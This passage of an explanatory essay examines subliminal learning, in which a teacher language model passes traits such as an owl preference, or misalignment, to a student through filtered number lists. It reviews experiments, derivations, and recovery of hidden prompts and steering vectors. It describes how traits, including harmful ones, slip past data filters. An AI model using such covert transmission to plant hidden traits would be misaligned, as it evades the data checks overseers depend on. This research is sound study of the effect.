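# Is a trait passed on through unrelated data located in the data or in the model trained on it?

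## The number-sequence experiment and three ways a trait could be located

Subliminal learning is an effect in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One model, the teacher, has a measurable tendency, or trait, such as naming owls as its favourite animal. The teacher writes text that shows no sign of owls, usually lists of numbers. A second model, the student, names owls too after training on that text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, a team with members at the AI company Anthropic and the research group Truthful AI, described the effect in a 2025 preprint and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026.

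The result is odd because there is a point, after the teacher has finished writing and before the student begins to train, when only the numbers exist. The preference for owls could be in the numbers at that point, too faint for people to notice. It could be in the model that will train on them, with the numbers only bringing it out. Or it could belong to the two together and to neither alone.

### What the experimenters did

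A language model uses a very large set of adjustable values, its weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word, a digit). Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. The weights a training run starts from are its initialization. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on a small dataset, so its initialization is the weights of that trained model.

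The team began with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, give the wording they used when they repeated the experiment. It opens "You love owls. You think about owls all the time", then names owls as the favourite animal and tells the model to let this love colour its answers. The prompt leaves the weights alone. GPT-4.1 without the prompt is the base model, and GPT-4.1 with it is the teacher. (The team also made some teachers by fine-tuning.)

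Next the teacher continues lists of numbers. In a typical request from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies five three-digit numbers and asks for up to ten more, separated by commas, with no other text. The owl teacher's reply began 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter then removes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, so the remaining lists, called the carrier data, cannot contain the word "owl". Van der Weijden and colleagues had each teacher write 30,000 replies, filtered them, and kept 10,000, so that every student trained on the same amount.

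The student starts as a fresh copy of the base model, without the owl prompt. Fine-tuning makes it better at predicting the teacher's replies to the same requests. With models whose weights are public, experimenters mostly do this with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the new weight matrix as

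$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen original, $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that the training adjusts, $r$ is the rank (the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$), and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, full fine-tuning adjusts a million values. LoRA at rank 8, the rank that Cloud's team used for its public-weight models, adjusts 16,000.

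Finally, the experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal in about fifty phrasings, sample many answers to each, and count the owls. They do the same with a control student, trained the same way on numbers from a model with no favourite. They need the control because GPT-4.1 sometimes picks owls anyway, and because fine-tuning on any numbers might shift its answers. Transfer is measured as the difference between how often the two students pick owls.

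*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release from the publisher, Nature Asia, reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The team also saw the effect when they used computer code instead of numbers. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one with harmful tendencies, gave harmful answers even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations.

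That darker case came first. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a co-author, recalls in Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find* that the team was studying a chatbot that had become hostile after training on flawed code. When asked for random numbers, it kept producing 666 and 420. The researchers removed the suggestive numbers and trained a second model on the rest, and the hostility reappeared. They then used a preference for owls to test whether a milder trait would pass the same way. The student model in that test had preferred dolphins before training.

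Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the GPT-4.1 version, since OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service it relied on. Evidence for the effect therefore comes increasingly from smaller public models, where it is real but inconsistent. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, a student made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored Donald Trump. The student then named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But for some animals (elephant, dog, tiger), the Qwen student named the target less often than the control did, and students made from the French model Ministral-8B barely changed.

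### The shared base model

In the original experiments, as restated in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the owl preference passed only to students made from the teacher's base model. It did not pass, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Late in 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that number sequences can also carry a preference between models with different random initializations, though usually much more weakly. So a shared base model makes a very large difference but is not strictly necessary.

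This makes the trait hard to locate. If the numbers contained information about owls, however obscure, we would expect any capable model to pick it up. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the central mystery of the subject is how meaningless data can pass on a meaningful trait. The dependence on a shared starting point suggests to them that the teacher leaves traces specific to its own model.

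People close to the work have compared it to human teaching, but their comparisons imply different locations for the trait. Sztyber-Betley likens the student to a pupil who learns only mathematics but picks up the teacher's accent. An accent is audible in every lesson, so in this comparison the trait is in the material, and a good enough listener could detect it. In Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, describes a professor who talks only about underwater basket weaving in class but drinks and gambles in private. Some of the students become addicted to both, though nobody could have heard the vice in the lectures. Neither comparison includes the shared base model. To match the experiment, the students would have to be copies of the professor made before the drinking and gambling began.

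### Three questions in one

"Where is the trait?" combines at least three questions. Can anyone recover the trait from the numbers, and if so, who? Which factor changes the student's behaviour when an experimenter varies it and holds the others fixed? What would make the numbers *about* owls, rather than just the output of a model with owls in its instructions?

A door key shows how the answers can differ. A locksmith can measure the cuts in a key and work out the pin heights of the lock it fits, without ever seeing the lock. The pin heights can therefore be recovered from the key alone, but only by someone who knows how locks work.

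Whether a door opens, by contrast, depends on both the key and the lock, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two the opening is located in. The result varies only with the key when you try several keys on one door, and only with the door when you try one key on several doors.

This is the key *to the cellar* because somebody cut it for the cellar and the household uses it there. Fitting the lock is not enough, since a stranger's key might turn the same lock by a fluke without being the cellar key. If the household changes the lock, the old key opens nothing, although a locksmith could still read the old pin heights from it and the label "old cellar key" would still be true.

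**Recovery.** The same split appears with the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell a trait teacher's sequences from control sequences. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, got a very different result by using the model that had written the numbers. They looked for the system prompt $s$ that makes the teacher's replies $y$ to the requests $x$ as probable as possible under the base model, which means minimizing the average of

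$$-\log p(y \mid x, s).$$

In theory, the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest value. The search only approximates that minimum, but 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the right animal. One, recovered from cat data, described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

These results are compatible, because a probe that judges one short list at a time can miss a bias that is clear across 10,000 lists. Access to the right model is not enough by itself. Seven competing search methods, most of them working directly with the same model, never identified the animal in any run. Whether the preference can be recovered therefore depends on both the model and the method used. Recovery also differs from transfer, since Hu and colleagues recovered the trait from some datasets that had not passed it to the corresponding student.

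**Difference-making.** If one holds the student and its training fixed and swaps the owl teacher's numbers for a neutral model's, the rate falls from over 60% to 12%. That comparison makes the data look responsible. But one can also hold the data fixed. Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen students on the same 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, one by full fine-tuning and one with LoRA at rank 1. The first named cats 3% of the time and the second 87%. Now the numbers are identical, and the whole difference comes from the training method. (Nief and colleagues had concluded from a similar contrast that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues then obtained strong transfer with full fine-tuning too, given 500,000 sequences.)

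The *reader* here means the student's starting weights together with the training procedure applied to them. Both the data and the reader affect whether a trait is passed on, and how much each matters depends on what the experimenter has done with the other. Tang and colleagues tested this by pairing teachers and students from different stages of a single model's pretraining, which let them change one side at a time. Some stages made effective teachers but poor students.

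These results alone do not show that the trait belongs to the data and the model as a pair. Kaufman (2006), in *Locks, Schlocks, and Poisoned Peas*, describes the view of the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle that gold is soluble in aqua regia, a strong acid mixture, only if some aqua regia exists. Boyle still counted this solubility as a quality of the gold, not of the acid or of the two together, just as being taller than someone requires a second person but belongs to the taller one. Even if Boyle was wrong about gold, a property of one thing can depend on a second thing without belonging even partly to the second. Someone who thinks the trait is in the data can therefore accept every result about readers and keep that view.

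**Aboutness.** Sztyber-Betley reports that the owl-loving model often produced 121, and notes that figure 121 in *Birds of America* shows a snowy owl. The eagle-loving model produced 747, which brings to mind the Boeing jet. If links like these drove the effect, one could argue that the numbers concern birds, but there is little evidence that they do. Someone looking for a link afterward could probably find one between almost any number and almost any animal. And when van der Weijden and colleagues plotted the numbers from a panda-loving Qwen teacher, the peaks fell in nearly the same places as in the control data, mostly at runs of consecutive digits such as 123 and 678.

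Suppose, though, that 121 does turn up more often when the teacher loves owls. It would then be evidence of an owl-loving teacher, as muddy boots are evidence of rain. Boots muddied by a burst pipe are misleading, but they aren't a false report about the weather, because they aren't a report at all. A list of numbers could be about owls in the way a sentence is only if it could misrepresent them.

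## The view that the trait is in the data

Someone who thinks the owl preference is in the numbers only needs to show that it can be recovered from them before any student trains on them, much as a person can work out from muddy boots that it has rained. They don't have to settle whether the numbers mean anything about owls. Hu and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the prompt can be uniquely identified from the numbers it produced, and their search method often finds something close to that prompt.

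### Why the numbers single out a prompt

Let $s^*$ be the teacher's system prompt. The teacher answers a request $x$ with the reply $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, s^*)$, where $p$ stands for the base model. Now put some other prompt $s$ in front of the same base model and ask how well it predicts the teacher's replies. Its average loss, over an unlimited supply of requests and replies, is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)}\left[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\right].$$

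The quantity in brackets splits into two pieces:

$$-\log p(y \mid x, s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s^*) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x, s^*)}{p(y \mid x, s)}.$$

The average of the first piece is the entropy $H$ of the teacher's replies, which is how unpredictable they remain to someone who has both the right model and the right prompt. The average of the second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same replies, it is

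$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

the average extra loss from using $Q$ to predict replies that really come from $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

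The entropy term does not depend on $s$. The divergence is zero when $s = s^*$, so no prompt can predict the data better than the one that generated them.

This works even when the bias is faint. Suppose a teacher answers every request with either "odd" or "even", and the owl prompt raises the share of "even" from 50% to 55%. The base model's average loss on these answers is 0.688 with the owl prompt and 0.693 without it. The difference of 0.005, which is the KL divergence, is far too small to detect in a single answer. Over 10,000 answers it adds up to about 50, so the whole collection is roughly $e^{50}$ times more probable with the owl prompt than without it.

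Some other prompt might still produce exactly the same replies as the true one. To rule this out, Hu's team extends a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The theorem concerns the distance between the internal states that two different inputs produce, treated as a function of the model's weights. Because a transformer, the usual design for a language model, consists of smooth operations, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The proof constructs weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. Random initialization avoids the zero-volume set with probability one, and ordinary gradient training never moves the weights into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six real models and found no two inputs that produced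 the same internal state.

Hu and colleagues extend this from internal states to output probabilities, so every prompt except the true one has a divergence above zero, though the theorem doesn't establish how far above. "You love owls" and "You adore owls" count as different prompts, and telling them apart could take more data than anyone would collect. That hardly matters for locating a preference, since recovering either prompt would reveal it.

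The assumptions matter more, because the experiments met none of them. The proof assumes unlimited data, no filtering, and replies sampled at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. In the experiments, each dataset held 10,000 replies that had passed a format filter. For Qwen, the sampler also drew only from the 20 most probable next tokens, narrowed to the ones that together made up 80% of the probability, and penalized repetition. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the true prompt will fit the real data best, though on average it did fit better than the prompts any search method found.

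### Searching for the prompt

Even if the true prompt has the lowest loss, finding it means searching a vast number of possible texts. Words also can't change by small amounts, so the search can't follow a gradient from one prompt to a slightly better one. The team's method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), avoids this problem by starting with something that isn't text.

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. SALVE puts 128 random vectors where the system prompt would normally go. Over 2,500 steps, gradient descent adjusts these vectors so that the base model better predicts the number lists, while the model's weights stay frozen. The result is a soft prompt, which works like an instruction but need not correspond to any words.

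The researchers then ask the model to repeat its system prompt. One of their four requests reads "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else." There are no words for the model to copy, but it often produces a readable description of what the vectors make it do. Nobody understands well why this works. It also fails fairly often, and the model instead gives a stock line such as "You are a helpful assistant".

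SALVE makes the process more reliable by using a search. It samples 64 possible opening sentences, tries each one as an ordinary system prompt, and measures how well the base model then predicts 256 of the training examples. It keeps the best four, samples 16 possible next sentences for each, and scores the longer prompts in the same way. After up to 12 rounds, it returns the lowest-loss text it has found. It never receives a list of animals or a reward for naming one.

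The team ran this five times on each of four Qwen datasets, made by teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The method identified the right animal in every cat and owl run, and in four of the five runs each for dogs and eagles. Given the recovered prompts, the base model named the target animal in 88% of its answers on average, compared with 98% for the teachers' real prompts.

None of the seven rival methods that never named the animal has a model put a learned prompt into words. OPRO has another language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, propose prompts from a few examples and the scores of earlier attempts. For the cat data it proposed a "strict numeric puzzle solver". GCG uses gradients to swap tokens one at a time, and GBDA learns a probability distribution over strings of tokens, but both produced gibberish. LARGO, the earlier method that SALVE builds on, does have a model put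 a soft prompt into words, and it named the animal in 17 runs.

| Prompt given to the base model | Average loss on the numbers | Runs naming the animal | How often the model then picks the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's real prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – | 5% |
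| No prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

The rival methods can work when the pattern is visible. The team made another dataset by telling the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7. OPRO found that rule in all five runs, and GCG found it in four.

The table also complicates the data view. GBDA's gibberish prompts predict the numbers almost as well as LARGO's fluent ones, yet they barely change the model's animal preferences. So among prompts that fall short of the true one, a good fit to the numbers does not show that a prompt conveys a preference for owls. SALVE finds the animal because it also uses the model's ability to put a soft prompt into words, which is not in the data. That ability can also produce the wrong animal, as when LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data praised "the beauty and elegance of cats".

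### Data that failed to change the student

Hu and colleagues then compared recovery with transfer in four models. Students made from two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, hardly changed their favourite animal after training on their teachers' numbers. SALVE still reliably recovered the teachers' preference from the same numbers, so weak transfer did not mean that the preference was absent from the data.

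This suggested to the team that the problem was how the students were trained. A system prompt acts through tokens at the start of a conversation, and standard LoRA training might be a poor way to imitate that. The team appended 16 meaningless tokens, either random vocabulary items or emojis, to the student's system prompt during training and testing. This was meant to give training more places to store something that works like an instruction. In a separate experiment, they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors.

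Both changes produced transfer in the Llama students. The unembedding matrix, at the model's output end, has as many values as the embeddings, but training it had less effect. The number of trainable values therefore can't explain the difference.

This is the best experimental evidence for the data view. The preference was already recoverable from the numbers, and a student could acquire it from them once its training changed. Lecture notes from MIT state more generally that a dataset's effect depends on how the dataset, the optimization procedure and the model interact. A defender of the data view can agree, because an effect can fail to appear for reasons unrelated to what the data contain.

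More data can also make a failed transfer succeed, both under full fine-tuning and with LoRA. In the blog post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026), Lawrence Feng reports that higher-rank LoRA students also needed more data. This comparison is less clean because the data changed as well as the outcome.

SALVE also cannot detect arbitrarily faint traces. When Hu's team diluted the Qwen datasets with random numbers or a neutral teacher's numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to prefer it.

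### Recovering a steering vector

Researchers can also give a teacher a trait without a system prompt, by using a steering vector. As a model processes text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to the activations, and the right vector makes the model favour owls. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that teachers made this way also pass on their preferences.

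Steering makes recovery easier to measure, because two vectors are easier to compare than two prompts. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained a vector on text that showed the bias openly, such as the answer "owl" to questions about favourite animals. They added this vector to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote number lists, and filtered the lists as usual. They then trained a new vector, starting from small random values, to make a frozen copy of the base model better at predicting the lists. This second training run did not use the original vector or any text about owls.

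The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random vectors with thousands of entries almost always score close to 0, and vectors trained on numbers from an unsteered model also scored close to 0. For the owl-steered Qwen teacher, the similarity averaged 0.80. Across the nine animals, Qwen's averages ran from 0.49 for tigers to 0.84 for penguins, and Llama's from about 0.45 to 0.60.

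The method also worked for whole sentences. The similarity was 0.97 for a Qwen teacher steered towards "AI is superior to humans", but only 0.16 for one steered towards a sentence about the hopelessness of everything. The researchers then added the recovered vectors to the model's activations at increasing strengths and asked it neutral questions such as "Who are you?" GPT-4o often correctly identified the bias from the answers.

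Ordinary students trained on the sentence data still gave those sentences a low probability. Morgulis and Hewitt conclude that the data already specify the direction of the shift, and that subliminal learning is limited by whether training shifts the student far enough. Blank and colleagues similarly found that students trained on data from steered teachers always learned the steering vector, whether or not they showed the trait in their answers.

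The numbers also preserve some information about where the steering happened. When Morgulis and Hewitt began steering the teacher at a later layer, the matching shift in the student's activations peaked at a later layer too. A layer number means something only for a particular model, so the data carried information about a change to that model as well as a preference for certain animals.

Experiments with steered teachers also help to show how much depends on the assumption of unlimited data. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained student vectors in two ways on the same number lists. One version used only the tokens the teacher had written, while the other used the teacher's full probabilities at every position, for instance how likely the teacher had been to write a 3 or a 7 instead. A few hundred lists were enough to recover the teacher's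 vector almost exactly from the full probabilities, but the student trained on written tokens was still well short after tens of thousands of lists.

The reason is that number lists respond strongly to some components of the steering vector and barely at all to others. To recover a weak component, training has to amplify a faint signal, and it amplifies the randomness of the sampled tokens along with it. In Chen and colleagues' approximation, the resulting error for a component approaches

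$$\frac{1}{N\lambda},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the lists respond to that component. With only 500 lists, the student's error fell for the first 100 updates and then rose to 2.8 times what it would have been if the student had learned nothing. More lists postponed the turning point. Sampling new replies to the same 500 requests helped as much as adding new requests, which indicates that the shortage was of samples and not of varied questions.

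These results cover small steering vectors, and prompted teachers may behave differently. Still, the results make the data view more precise. The teacher's probabilities identify the trait quickly, but the file holds just one random draw from them at each position, so the trait becomes clear only as the draws accumulate. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in students' behaviour. Larger sets of independently generated data strengthened the teacher's preference in the student, and often sharpened a vague tendency into the specific trait. If the owl preference is in the data, it is in the collection as a whole, and a single list may contain almost none of it.

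Each recovery method also works best on data from the kind of teacher it assumes. Morgulis and Hewitt found in early tests that their vector method failed on data from prompted teachers. SALVE, which looks for a prompt, identified the animal in only 22 of 108 runs on data from steered teachers. In another 36 runs, it tested a prompt with the right animal but rejected it because some other text predicted the numbers better. A person trying to read an unknown dataset would therefore have to guess how its author had changed the teacher.

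### Recovery by a model that did not write the data

The main objection to the data view is that these recoveries all rely on the model that wrote the data. In the proof, the same $p$ generates the replies and scores the candidate prompts. SALVE and the vector method both search inside a frozen copy of the teacher's base model. A critic can therefore accept every result so far and still say that the preference is in the numbers and Qwen together.

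Qwen was the same in each run, and only the numbers changed. It produced prompts about cats from the cat data and prompts about owls from the owl data, so the information that distinguished the two was in the numbers. But distinguishing them can take very little information. If a model contained a numbered list of animals, a file containing only the number 4 could pick out owls, and nobody without the list could tell that the file referred to them.

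So far, models other than the one being trained have done badly at detecting traits in data like these. GPT-5.4-mini's failure with the number lists is weak evidence, since it saw only five examples in each round. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o look for hidden biases in innocuous-looking datasets, and it detected none of the four. The researchers did better using the model that was about to train on the data. Before training, they averaged its activations over the dataset, added the average back in while it answered test questions, and observed how its answers changed.

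For a dataset that raised a Qwen model's preference for pandas from 13% to 30%, this method predicted 26%. But it predicted 22% for a Ronald Reagan dataset that produced 98%, and it predicted that a New York dataset would raise a preference that instead collapsed. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of the added activations by picking the best result from a range, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are.

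Failure to find a trait in data does not prove that it is absent. Hu and colleagues trained two models on a cipher, then ran SALVE on 317 harmful examples written in it. With a model trained on the cipher, at least one of four runs in every setting returned a prompt that gave harmful instructions or referred to harmful topics. With the same model before that training, the prompts were generic in all but one case. The harmful content was known to be in the text, but recovering it took a model trained on the cipher.

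A recovery by a model that had no part in making the data would answer the objection better. Hu and colleagues have one, but from a different kind of data called preference data, in which each entry has a question and two answers, one marked as better. From about 740,000 existing entries they picked 25,000 by checking which ones a small model, OLMo-2-1B, agreed with more when its prompt told it to be sycophantic (to flatter users and agree with them). They made a second selection with a prompt describing an evil AI. Then they ran SALVE with OLMo-2-1B and with four models that had played no part in the selection, looking for prompts that would make each model favour the answers marked as better.

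To score a recovered prompt, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 read it and guess five ways the data might change a model's behaviour. In a separate call, the same model judged whether any of the guesses matched the hidden trait. The success rate across all five models averaged 62% for sycophancy and 74% for the evil AI. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen entries almost always scored near zero.

From the evil-AI selection, Qwen produced a character "whose sole purpose is to spread misery and cause suffering". From the sycophancy selection, OLMo-3-7B produced "I will only compliment you", followed by a warning that it was very judgmental about carbs. Recovery was uneven, with two of Qwen's three sycophancy prompts scoring zero and Llama's prompts doing poorly on both traits.

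This shows that a hidden trait can be recovered without the model that put it there, but not that the same is true of number lists. The preference data are in ordinary language. If the selection favoured slightly warmer or more agreeable answers, the 25,000 entries would contain a real difference in tone, and any model that knows English could respond to it. The models in this test were unrelated, but they had all learned to read the same kind of text. They have no comparable shared knowledge that links one run of three-digit numbers to owls and another to cats. The selected data also changed the behaviour of unrelated students, which number lists seldom do.

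Hu and colleagues do not report running SALVE with Llama on the numbers that Qwen wrote under the owl prompt, which is the obvious next test. If that test recovered the owl preference, the objection would be much weaker. If it didn't, the numbers would still differ from a neutral model's, but the preference would be usable information, meaning information that improves some models' predictions and not others'.

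## The view that the trait is in the model that reads the data

According to the second view, the student's weights already contain whatever makes up a liking for owls, and training on a list of numbers only brings it out. So the list doesn't have to describe owls, any more than the file containing only the number 4 did.

Some students' answers make this view plausible. Nief and colleagues mention replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" from students that had trained only on numbers. A student that Blank and colleagues trained on numbers from a teacher with a pirate prompt described its typical day as "plundering, drinking, map-reading, and womanizing". A model can hardly learn to make puns, or learn what pirates do all day, from comma-separated numbers. The base model learned those things from ordinary text in pretraining.

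Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on how training works, and not all of the researchers present their findings as a claim about where a trait is located. Someone who thinks the trait is in the data could also accept the model-specific traces that Blank's team describes, for instance.

### A student's first training step

Cloud's team proved a theorem that explains why a student with the teacher's starting weights should move towards the teacher, even when it trains on irrelevant inputs. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. If the shared starting weights are $\theta_0$, the teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + D$, where $D$ is the small change that gave it the trait. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each output on the carrier inputs (here, the requests for numbers) changes when each weight changes slightly. To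 a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by $JD$.

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and trains to match the teacher's outputs. If $\delta$ is the change in its weights so far, its squared error is

$$L(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|J\delta - JD\|^2.$$

Gradient descent reduces this error. Starting from $\delta = 0$, a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J D.$$

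The inner product of this step with $D$ shows whether the student is heading in the teacher's direction:

$$D^\top \Delta = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\, \|JD\|^2 \geq 0.$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the first step never points away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if $D$ has no first-order effect on the carrier outputs. The derivation doesn't require the inputs to have any connection with owls.

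The formula also separates the data's contribution from the student's. The data provide $JD$, the effect of the teacher's change on the number outputs, and the student provides $J^\top$, which turns that effect back into a change in weights. If we ignore any differences between the two models' outputs before the teacher acquired its trait, the step for a student with a different Jacobian $K$ would be $\eta K^\top J D$. Its inner product with $D$ is $\eta\,(KD)^\top(JD)$, which can be positive or negative. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that transfer requires both information in the teacher's outputs and a student update that lines up, through the weights that both kinds of output share, with directions that affect the trait.

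### One number, two students

A model with two weights shows how much the student can matter. Both weights start at zero. The model's number output is $w_1 + w_2$, and its trait is $w_1$. Training moves the teacher's weights to $(1, 1)$, so the teacher has a trait of +1 and outputs the number 2, which is the student's entire training dataset.

A student with the same wiring is now trained to output 2. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises them together until they reach $(1, 1)$. The student's trait is then +1, like the teacher's.

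Another student has the number output $w_1 - w_2$ and the trait $w_2$. Training raises the output by raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount. Training stops at $(1, -1)$, where the output is $1 - (-1) = 2$. This student fits the data just as well, but its trait is −1.

Nobody could tell from the number 2 alone which of these would happen. Real networks aren't wired by hand, but the Jacobian depends on the weights, so two networks with the same design and different random starting weights are in effect wired differently. A defender of the data view can reply that training on −2 would have reversed the trait in both students. The example shows that the same datum can have opposite effects, but it doesn't show that the datum contributes nothing.

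The theorem guarantees only that the student's weights as a whole move towards the teacher's, and the trait can still move the other way. Suppose the number output is $2w_2 - w_1$ and the trait is $w_1$ again. A teacher at $(1, 1)$ now outputs 1, and a student with identical wiring reaches $(-0.2, 0.4)$. The inner product of the student's change with the teacher's is 0.2, which is positive as the theorem requires, but the student's trait has fallen. Real teachers take many gradient steps, and the theorem rules out this outcome only if the teacher acquired the trait in a single step, because $D$ then points in the direction that most increases the trait.

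The student's first step can also point far from $D$ without violating the theorem. Chen and colleagues found that more data made this step more precise but couldn't align it with the teacher's steering vector, because the factor corresponding to $J^\top J$ weights the vector's components unevenly. Repeated steps on the teacher's full probabilities corrected most of this distortion, but after 10,000 steps the student had recovered only 77% of the components that affect number lists least.

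The theorem does not directly apply to the owl experiment. The teacher there has a system prompt but the same weights as the base model, so $D$ is zero.

### A preference as a direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues address this problem by arguing that a system prompt acts largely like a steering vector, which works like a set of extra weights that are zero in the base model. If so, the prompted teacher has something like a $D$, and a student can acquire it through training.

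The team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They computed a teacher vector by running the base model on number requests with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt, then averaging the difference in its activations. They computed a student vector by comparing the trained student's activations with the base model's, using the neutral prompt for both. The student's activations shifted steadily towards the teacher vector during training, while a control student's cosine similarity to that vector stayed around 0.1.

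They then added or removed each vector to see whether it was enough to produce the effect, and whether the effect needed it:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher vector enough? | Steer the base model with it, without the trait prompt, while it writes the numbers | Students acquire the trait |
| Is the teacher vector needed? | Keep the trait prompt but remove the vector while the teacher writes | Almost no transfer |
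| Is the student vector enough? | Add it to the untrained base model | The model shows the trait |
| Is the student vector needed? | Reset the trained student to the base model's value along this direction | More than half of the trait behaviour disappears |

Across several LoRA settings, students trained on numbers from a steered teacher named cats about 20 times as often as the base model did. Blank and colleagues got similar results with code and paraphrased text, and with a teacher that had acquired its preference through fine-tuning. They don't claim that the vector explains the effect completely. In Qwen, adding the student vector did not reproduce the full preference for cats, and removing it did not eliminate the preference.

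They also used steering to predict which preferences would pass to students. For each of 16 animals, they added the teacher vector to untrained Qwen and measured how often it named that animal. They separately trained a student on numbers from a teacher with the matching prompt. The steered model's rate and the student's rate had a correlation of 0.752. Steering never made Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't acquire a preference for any of them. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student showed no preference for them after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it named peacocks about as often as the steered model did. Steering also predicted transfer in Llama and OLMo models.

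So a test that involves no number data predicts fairly well which students will change. That suggests the base model limits which preferences it can acquire. But the team obtained each vector by running the trait prompt, so a weak vector might instead mean that the prompt barely affected the teacher. In that case, the raccoon numbers may have contained little about raccoons.

The team's experiments with random vectors are more informative. Students learned the steered teacher's vector even when it was random, and they became better at predicting the teacher's numbers, but they didn't acquire a recognizable trait. The same happened with vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, which had hardly changed the teacher's answers to ordinary questions.

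Training on the numbers can therefore pass on a direction whether or not it gives the model a recognizable trait. One direction makes Qwen talk like a pirate while another doesn't produce a trait at all, because the rest of Qwen responds differently to the added values. This is good evidence that the model turns the direction into a preference, but the direction still had to come from the numbers.

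The data may not have to specify the trait very fully. Li and colleagues trained Qwen students to match a cat-loving teacher's internal state, which has 3,584 values at each position, but showed them only a few of those values. Students that saw two to five randomly chosen values named cats 50–63% of the time, compared with about 3% for an unbiased model. With one value, the rate was about 6%. The students saw these few values across a whole dataset, so they received more information in total than the small number of values suggests.

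An experiment in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also suggests that accidental details of a particular model matter, because adding random noise to the weights strengthened the effect. Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of this test and caution that the noise may not have been the cause.

### Random numbers without a teacher

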